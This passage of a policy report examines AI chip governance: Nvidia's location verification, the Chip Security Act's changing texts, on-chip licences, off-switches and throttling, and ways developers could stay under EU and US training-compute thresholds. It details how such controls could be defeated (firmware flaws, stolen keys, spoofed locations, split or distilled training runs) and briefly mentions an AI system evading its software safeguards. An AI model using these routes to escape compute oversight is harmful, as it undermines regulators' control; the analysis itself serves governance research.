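The strength of the evidence depends on the chip's generation. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It provides remote attestation, a signed proof of a chip's identity and software, only for the newer two. For Hopper chips, it relies on unsigned reports from software on the owner's computer, which the owner could try to falsify to deceive Nvidia. The chips in Operation Gatekeeper were all Hopper chips, either H100s or H200s.

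Nvidia has also not explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. The formula's guarantee holds if the system times the signed reply from the GPU itself, but not if it times only a message from the server, because a server in Thailand can send that message while the GPU is elsewhere. Voltgrid News cites a warning that well-resourced opponents could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

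The requirement also doesn't cover some smuggling routes. The buyers in Operation Gatekeeper posed as ordinary customers inside the United States and stored the chips in local warehouses, so a rule for foreign neoclouds would not have applied to them. The rule would probably have worked against a company like OBON, provided Nvidia noticed that the software never started reporting.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

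Congress has considered requiring verification by law since May 2025, when Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. News reports disagree on whether the bill mandates location tracking. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen wrote for Reuters in November 2026 that it would require chip makers to track the location of advanced processors. ZDNet Korea reported in March that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee had just approved 42–0 did not require them to install location tracking or a remote off-switch.

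Much of the disagreement disappears when the successive texts are read side by side. The original wording comes from a summary in The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*, and the second version from an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version at length and compares its deadlines with the original ones. The most recent text is another House Rules Committee amendment (2026).

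| Version | What the chip's security mechanism must do | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Implement location verification" | 180 days |
| August 2025 | Permit "location verification" | One year |
| March 2026 | Enable "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip | One year |
| June 2026 | The same as in March | One year |

Since March 2026, the bill has required a result without prescribing the method. The March text lists several mechanisms that would qualify, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks based on signal delay. The Commerce Department would choose among them and could decide that audits are enough. Supporters still describe the bill in its older terms. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar praised it for "implementing location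 verification". In December Eastland described the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the newer wording better.

The choice matters because audits allegedly failed in the Super Micro case. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The Commerce Department could add surprise visits by regulation, but the March text would not require it to.

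The bill does contain a rule for chips that fail to reply. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time for repairs. Evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism, would also have to be reported. These reports would give BIS a reason to investigate when a chip stopped replying. The rule's usefulness would depend heavily on how much time was allowed for repairs, since smugglers moved the $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks, if the indictment is right.

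Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess them, and could then decide against requiring them or take up to two more years to do so. The original bill gave the department one year for the assessment and obliged it to act on the result. ZDNet Korea reports that the Commerce Secretary could also waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness, after consulting other departments. The department could keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but the bill would not require it to.

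In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's plan to require location checks from its customers weakens the objection that they are infeasible. The objection that they are untested is stronger, because nobody has published a trial of Fleet Intelligence against people trying to deceive it.

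On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act. Eastland reported the next day that the bill had changed only minimally and that the final text of the defence package was still to come. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the bill was not law as of 4 December.

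## Restrictions built into AI chips

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. Researchers have therefore designed chips that would report how much work they have done, or that would slow down or stop unless they had permission to run. Such a function, built into a chip or its firmware, is called a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). Simpler HEMs are common in consumer products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, which uses one to block unauthorised applications. No AI chip yet needs a regulator's permission to run, so the evidence on these designs comes mostly from papers and simulations.

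### Remote attestation

Some Nvidia data-centre chips can already give signed proof of their identity and firmware. This is called remote attestation, and it produces evidence but restricts nothing by itself. The chip holds a private key that its owner should not be able to read, and the maker keeps the matching public key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding readings from meters on the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it has run. A developer could use these to prove how much computation a training run took.

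A developer can submit accurate readings but leave out some of its chips. If it trains a model on 10,000 chips and hands over readings from only 6,000, every signature will be valid, but the total will be 40% too low. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also want to verify which chips are connected to one another, possibly by encrypting the traffic between them. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, but they expect NVLink would need its own circuits. Ansari notes that the H100's confidential computing does not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, so it cannot yet attest to a whole large training run.

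If attestation fails, the chip keeps working as before. The verifier learns only that a signature is missing or wrong, and a regulator has to decide what to do about it.

### Licences that a chip can check offline

An expiring licence adds an automatic penalty. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

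When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. It then records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does not compute. The chip needs no network connection for this, because it only checks a stored licence against a stored key.

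Petrie's example licence permits 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

That is almost the same as the seven days that Nvidia's AI Enterprise software tolerates a lost connection. In seven days, 20,000 H100s could do about half of a 10^25 FLOP training run. An owner could also save up licences to keep chips working after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

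To reject used licences, the chip needs a record that its owner cannot reset. Petrie proposes using spare fuses on the chip, each of which can blow only once, but there may be only tens or hundreds of them. A chip with 100 spare fuses that blew one for each 6.8-day licence would run out in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and the chip could then run for up to 18 days after the regulator wanted it to stop. Every restart also wastes the rest of the current licence.

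Petrie estimated that developers could produce a basic version of the firmware in three months and a more robust one in six. Nvidia's mining limiter was more complicated because it had to recognise a particular kind of work, which this firmware would not. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary firmware checks and protection against installing older versions. But if the maker signed a flawed version, owners who had not installed a later one could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

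Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence would run at 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. He compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that sells licences for extra features on Intel chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would disable a chip if its licence expired or someone tampered with it. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and does not claim perfect security.

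### Off-switches spread through the chip

A firmware licence depends on a few components, so an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. A separate licence module would be especially weak, according to a comment on the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, because an attacker who could imitate the signal it sends to let the GPU run would no longer need a licence.

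*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and has its own counter of permitted operations. An authoriser, such as a national regulator, holds the private key. The blocks contain only the hardwired public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.

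Suppose that a chip has 1,000 blocks and the authoriser grants half a day at a time. One licence cycle then works as follows:

1. The chip starts with every counter at zero, and the blocks keep their circuits switched off.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, the challenge. The owner collects the 1,000 challenges, about 16 kilobytes of data, and sends them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a permit for each challenge. Each block checks the signature and the challenge, then adds the permitted number of operations to its counter.
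4. The counter falls by one with each operation. At 1.7 billion operations a second, half a day's allowance is about 7.3 × 10^13.
5. The owner requests new permits before the counters reach zero. If none arrive, the blocks switch their circuits off and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

A used permit fails at step 3 because it answers an old challenge. If a million such chips received permits twice a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.7 × 10^12 permits, and the chance that a new challenge matched any earlier one would be about 10^-26. The paper gives a number of permits ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the chance is negligible either way.

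This scheme needs regular communication with the authoriser, whereas the firmware design lets an owner store licences in advance. The paper suggests permits that last for days, so that a network fault does not stop lawful work. It also suggests carrying data by hand on storage devices in an emergency. Air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, would have to send out some data in every cycle, and their operators may worry that someone could hide secrets in that data.

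An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, but here the attacker must bypass nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker could bypass any one block safely 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without a failure would be

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004.

The attempts would not be independent if every block had the same design error. The paper therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. Even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

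Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who disturb a chip's power supply or extract secrets by measuring it. Measurement poses little threat to the main design, because its blocks contain no secrets. But some of the alternative blocks share a secret with the authoriser and would need protection against measurement.

### Rules that can change after the sale

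Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would check what a chip is computing, whereas an off-switch only controls whether it runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-protected enclosure that monitors an AI chip's activity and checks it against the current rules. In the most robust version described, data passes through the guarantee processor on its way to and from the chip. To enforce a limit on training compute, the guarantee processors on many chips would exchange authenticated messages and add up the operations in the training run.

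Each device would be made with a built-in list of parties, such as a group of governments, and enough of them would have to approve any new rule. If a job broke a rule, the guarantee processor could block it without harming the chip. Breaking into the enclosure could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for verifying past work. They want tampering to disable the chip when the device enforces promises about future work, because an owner could otherwise break those promises by removing the guarantee processor.

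An early proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), called for assurance that no credible effort could break the rules. According to Ansari, the designers now accept that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that fully automatic on-chip checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty. Development has been slow. *can hardware save us from software*, an undated forum post, reports about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says that flexHEGs were not ready for deployment and had no active projects.

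### Slowing a chip down by degrees

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose a chip that would slow AI work without shutting it down, by restricting parts of its memory system that no software can reach. They are mainly concerned with an AI system that gets around its software safeguards, though they also consider human attackers.

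They tested this on a simulated A100 running common language-model calculations. When they cut the chip's level-2 cache, which keeps recently used data close to the processors, to an eighth of its size, prompt processing slowed by 80% but text generation hardly changed. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed text generation, by 80%. They also selected limits on the cache's bandwidth and on access to a smaller shared memory, which moderately slowed prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

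The order to slow down could come from a detector on the chip or from a trusted authority that signs a message with its key. Ma and colleagues leave open who that authority would be. An owner could try to block the message. Expiring licences avoid this problem because a chip stops if it doesn't receive a new licence. A designer could combine the two and slow the chip when its licence expires. But an owner could make up for an 80% cut in speed by using five times as many chips. The simulations covered only inference, so they do not show how much the same controls would slow training.

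### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms for governing compute, including some that need no change to the chip. Some mechanisms appear twice below because their simpler versions are closer to being ready for use.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising training where customers cooperate; coarse monitoring of electricity use; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting duties for large training runs |
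| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; customer checks; location checks in software; a chip registry; attestation with existing security features; external limits on cluster size; wider control of chip-making supplies |
| Requires research and development | Meters on the chip; attestation of workloads; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEGs; attestation that can resist a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
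| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures; limits on connections between chips, built into the chips |

"Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. Most of the restrictions built into chips also need fundamental research, and Ansari considers remote disablement speculative on political grounds as well. The ratings can be reconciled with Petrie's estimate of six months for a firmware licence, because Petrie was describing a minimal version that would not withstand physical attack, while Ansari asks whether a regulator could rely on the mechanism against a determined owner.

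### What an attack would cost

If an attack costs F to develop and c to apply to each chip, using it on n chips costs F ÷ n + c per chip. The most dangerous attacks have a very small c. These include attacks that exploit design flaws, because once somebody finds a way around a faulty licence check, anyone can copy it, as hobbyists did with vgpu_unlock. Reusing one licence on thousands of chips would also cost almost nothing if the chips did not check serial numbers and identities.

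Physical tampering has a much larger c because an attacker has to repeat the alterations on every chip. Nobody has measured how long these would take, but suppose an attacker had to alter 1,000 security blocks on a chip and spent an hour on each. One machine would need about six weeks per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips, the scale that the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant to prevent, would take 1,000 machines more than a year.

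Stolen keys are easy to reuse. A thief with the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and one with the maker's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. Petrie suggests requiring several organisations to sign each licence. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. Losing the keys could be just as serious, because nobody could renew the licences and every chip would stop working permanently. The authoriser would need backup copies, each of which is another target for thieves.

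A supply-chain attack also affects many chips at once, because someone involved in design or manufacture could add a hidden way around the restriction to a whole production run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could also physically attack selected chips. States have specialised laboratories and might corrupt the supply chain. Ansari concludes that circumvention should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and that an attack by a state should leave evidence. CNAS (2024) had also called tamper-evident chips a promising next step for settings where inspectors can occasionally examine them.

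Evidence of tampering deters only attackers who care about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish these covert attackers from those who attack openly and do not mind discovery. A state that had smuggled chips for its own military would be unlikely to let inspectors examine them.

A chip that disabled itself could still stop such a state, but a false alarm could also disable a lawful owner's chips. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* gives the example of an air-conditioning failure that sets off the chips' tamper protection. If each chip had a false alarm once in 100 years, a cluster of 20,000 would lose 200 chips a year, worth $5 million at $25,000 each. An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose until the owner lost patience with the protection. According to the post, guarding the data centre and detecting break-ins is much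 easier than building a box that no state can open.

### Why existing GPU security is not enough

Nvidia designed the H100's confidential computing to protect cloud customers from one another and from the provider's software. The customer wants this protection to work, and the provider has a business reason not to break into its own servers.

A licence reverses these interests because the chip must now guard against its owner, who benefits if the protection fails. The owner controls the building, the power supply and every cable, and can spend months on one chip without anyone noticing. Commercial security systems generally aren't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. CNAS, which supports HEMs, concedes that existing HEMs would need much stronger protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access.

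In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the servers defeated several confidential-computing systems. This implies that a valid attestation is only as trustworthy as the people who control access to the machine.

### A proposal to build on Nvidia's driver licences

The forum post *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* starts from Nvidia's driver licences, which help the company sell its more expensive products. It proposes that AI chips accept only signed drivers and stop working unless they regularly receive a signal from a regulator. Owners would have to document each chip's movements from seller to user and give inspectors access to the hardware. If an owner refused an audit or could not account for a chip, the regulator would stop sending the signal.

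Most small companies would notice little, since regulators could usually skip audits of a firm with 16 H100s and concentrate on one with 140,000. According to the post, Nvidia will probably cooperate, because complicated rules would make it harder for smaller chip makers to compete.

One commenter objected that the scheme would disable air-gapped systems that handle classified or sensitive data. The author and another commenter replied that these systems would need only a signed file, which staff could bring in from outside. Petrie's design, in which the chip checks stored licences, shows how this could work. The reply is weaker for schemes that require a fresh challenge from each chip.

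The commenter also warned that whoever controlled the signal could shut down critical infrastructure. The author answered that American regulators would control it for hardware sold to American organisations, and that other countries could have their own agencies. This would reduce the fear of a foreign kill switch, but a country with its own agency could also license chips for uses that the United States wanted to prevent. A country's own government, or someone who stole its key, could still shut down essential services.

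The commenter's third objection was that the US government's plan for the Clipper chip had failed in the 1990s. The chip encrypted communications but gave officials a way to read them. The author replied that ordinary consumers would never deal with the AI scheme and that weakened encryption does far more harm than the scheme would.

Because vgpu_unlock bypassed a restriction enforced in the driver, putting this restriction there looks like a more practical weakness, and it would be safer in the chip or its firmware. The author concedes that the scheme would not stop an extremely capable opponent and aims it mainly at large companies that generally obey the law.

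### The chips already in use

The world's existing AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, have no mechanism that lets a regulator stop them from running. O'Gara and colleagues therefore especially value mechanisms that chipmakers can add to existing hardware. Petrie suggests requiring owners to install licensing firmware, or making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. These incentives could work with large cloud companies but probably not with the owner of a smuggled chip, who has no warranty to lose and no reason to install the firmware.

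Mechanisms built into hardware work only on new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEGs to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip makers started work at the beginning of 2027, the transition would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in computing power would delay it, because older chips would remain competitive for longer.

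Even then, most of the old chips might still work. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the number of H100s needed to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days is

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 3,200.

The low end of CNAS's estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 10,000. If these were all H100s, they could carry out three such runs at once. Restrictions built into new chips could eventually cover the largest training runs, which need the newest chips, but they could not prevent a run of a fixed size while enough old chips still worked.

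### Backdoors and kill switches

Some governments will object to these mechanisms even if they work perfectly. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs did not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He also cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

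Reber distinguished built-in controls from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia later weakened this distinction by making its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, although the tool reportedly only reads data and cannot switch a GPU off. If a law required off-switches, Nvidia could no longer tell China that its chips have none, and Chinese buyers would have another reason to prefer Huawei.

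Petrie and Aarne would make flexHEG designs open source so that buyers could look for backdoors. This might reassure buyers about secret surveillance, but even a disclosed off-switch gives someone else power over the chip. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

Supporters reply that the alternative may be a complete ban. CNAS argues that the United States applies its export controls so broadly because it cannot tell who has a chip or how they use it. With reliable HEMs, the United States could allow more sales, and foreign companies would have less reason to remove American parts from their products. CNAS recommends exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions, which would also give chip makers a commercial reason to develop those features. To avoid a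 rushed introduction, it favours starting with simple location checks and doing more research on the other mechanisms.

Lennart Heim, one of the main advocates of compute governance, is more cautious. Ansari cites a warning from Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of compute could entrench inequalities of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Heim co-wrote, called remote enforcement through hardware highly speculative and unproven.

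Petrie and colleagues have suggested sharing control among several governments. If every government had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing. If a majority were enough, no single government could, but a bloc of allies could still shut down a rival's chips.

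## Limits on training compute, and training methods that fall outside them

No AI chip yet counts the operations in a training run for a regulator. Laws that impose duties based on training compute therefore rely on developers to count them, and whether those duties apply can depend on which operations the law assigns to a model.

### Three laws and the size of their thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

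California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law aims to prevent catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold. None of the three laws forbids a training run above its threshold.

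An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves around 40% of that. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 GPUs.

The roughly 29,000 GPUs would draw more than 36 megawatts before cooling, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. The run would cost about $140 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A run at the European threshold would use a tenth as much compute, which would take about 2,900 GPUs and cost about $14 million.

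### Which operations count

The most detailed rules for counting training compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's page dates them to July 2025, so the July 2026 date in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) is probably a mistake.

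Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for failed experiments and safety tests.

California's definition is shorter. Orrick reports that it covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. In the table comparing the two laws, "Not specified" means California's definition does not mention the item, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether it is covered.

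| Computation | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Not counted | Not specified |
| Training separate models whose weights are then merged | Counted | Not specified |
| Training a larger model that the new one imitates | Not counted | Not specified |
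| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not counted |

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 and later amended it to follow California's law more closely.

Unlike TPP, the EU's count gives every operation the same weight, regardless of precision. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could reach either threshold with about half as many GPUs. An inspector who estimated a run's FLOP from the number of chips would also need to know the precision.

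The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This matters little for the largest models, but it makes the limit imprecise for providers training close to it.

### Dividing a run into parts

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by treating one long training run as several short ones. The EU guidelines largely prevent this when a single developer does all the work, because they treat everything it does after the main training run starts as development of the same model, including work done after release. Spreading the run over several cloud accounts may hide the total from each cloud company, but it doesn't change the total that legally counts toward the threshold.

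Developers can also train parts of a model separately and join them. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta copied a 7-billion-parameter model, trained each copy on a different subject, such as mathematics or programming, and combined the copies into a mixture-of-experts model. The copies did not have to communicate during their separate training. But training the original model took most of the total computation, and the combined model needed further joint training. The method is therefore weak evidence that a developer could build a leading model entirely from small, independent runs. In any case, the EU guidelines count the computation used to train all the merged parts.

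Compute used by unconnected companies is harder to add up. Suppose one company trains and releases a model using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 exceeds the European threshold. But under the guidelines, the second company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, which would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP here. The first company isn't responsible for the second company's changes, so apparently neither would have to notify the Commission.

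Further companies could repeat the process. If each added just under a third of the compute already in the model it received, four additions would multiply the original total by

(4/3)^4 ≈ 3.2.

The Commission can depart from the one-third rule, which is only indicative, and can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. A stricter rule applies to a company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model. If that model was below the systemic-risk threshold, the company becomes a provider once it adds a third of 10^23 FLOP. The gap is therefore mainly open to companies that modify models whose training compute is published or easy to estimate. California's definition has no one-third rule and seems to count the original run and later training together.

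Fine-tuning will seldom reach the European limit, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to Ansari. The Commission currently expects few modifications to meet the criterion. Fine-tuning can still change which requests a model refuses, including by removing its safety training, so a rule based on compute is a poor way to find such modifications.

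### Training over many sites

To train over slow links, GPUs have to exchange their corrections to the model less often than after every step. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *DiLoCo* (2023), adapting methods for training on data spread over many devices. It works as follows:

1. Each site receives a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data.
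2. The site trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. It then works out how far its parameters have moved and sends out only this overall change.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model. The update also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which keeps the training steady.
5. Every site starts again from the new shared model.

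The average bandwidth that a site needs is roughly

size of the update ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step).

An update to a model with 10 billion parameters is 20 GB at two bytes per parameter. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, each site must send 2 GB a second. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, each site must send only 4 MB a second, or 32 megabits, which an ordinary broadband line can carry. In practice, a faster connection is better because the GPUs sit idle during the exchange. To limit the wait to 5% of the 5,000 seconds of training, a site would have to send the update within 250 seconds, at about 640 megabits a second.

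In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, training split across eight groups of processors worked as well as ordinary training, even though the groups communicated 500 times less often. The models had at most 400 million parameters, so this did not show that the method would work for large ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart between exchanges. The drift tends to get worse with more sites or longer gaps. Each site must also hold the whole model. With common training methods, that takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs more than a terabyte of GPU memory at every site.

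Two later projects trained much larger models over the internet. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, after training it on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed each number to 8 bits, which together cut traffic about 400-fold. Participants could join the training run for Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, without the organisers' permission. Its developers called it the largest training run of its kind. The total compute figures in the table are estimates based on six operations per parameter for each token.

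| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times smaller | 1,700 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times smaller | 210 times smaller |

The largest training run over the internet grew about eightfold in 16 months. If that rate continued, such a run would reach the European threshold in early 2028 and the American ones in the second half of 2029. Two projects are a very weak basis for a forecast, though, and the next one's budget may be smaller or larger. Covenant-72B also had modest results for its date. Its developers compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Nearly three years later, Covenant-72B achieved broadly similar results with a little over half as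 much compute, but developers in ordinary data centres had improved their efficiency much more in that time.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance powerful. But this depends on dividing the training into tasks that consumer hardware can handle.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't exempt a developer from the laws, because they count operations wherever the chips are. When a group develops a model together, the European Commission usually treats the group's coordinator as the provider. Enforcement is harder, because each site can be small. A run of 10^25 FLOP could use 29 sites with 100 H100s each, and each site would draw only about 125 kilowatts before cooling, so an inspector looking for unusual electricity use would probably miss it. But the coordinator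 still has to recruit participants and eventually release or sell the model, and both are hard to do in secret.

### Distilling a larger model

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers can train the student on the teacher's answers or, if they have full access to the teacher, on the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The student learns more from a good answer that includes the reasoning behind it than from an ordinary web page, so it needs less training to reach a given level of performance.

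In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. It fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large reasoning model, R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave the same base model extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0%. Distillation worked better and took less compute. But the base model had already been trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, so distillation had not replaced ordinary training.

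The EU counts the student's training and the generation of private synthetic data, but not the teacher's training. Suppose that a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token and writes a trillion tokens for the student, which takes

2 × 200 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its official total is 5.4 × 10^24, about half the threshold. Including the teacher's training would make the total more than ten times higher. The developer could reduce the official total slightly by publishing the synthetic data, since the guidelines exclude data that anyone can access.

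The teacher in this example is above the threshold, so its provider has duties if it puts the teacher on the European market. A company might try to avoid these duties by keeping the teacher for internal use and selling only the student, but it is unclear whether that would work. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. The Commission could therefore argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher. That argument would not apply to an unconnected company that bought access to the teacher and distilled it.

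A developer may be better placed than a regulator to stop outsiders from distilling its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic noticed the pattern in its own records, but only after the companies had allegedly obtained much of the material. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor distillation.

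Legislators can extend a compute threshold to cover distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. That leaves out cheaper projects, such as fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, which costs far less.

### Moving compute from training to inference

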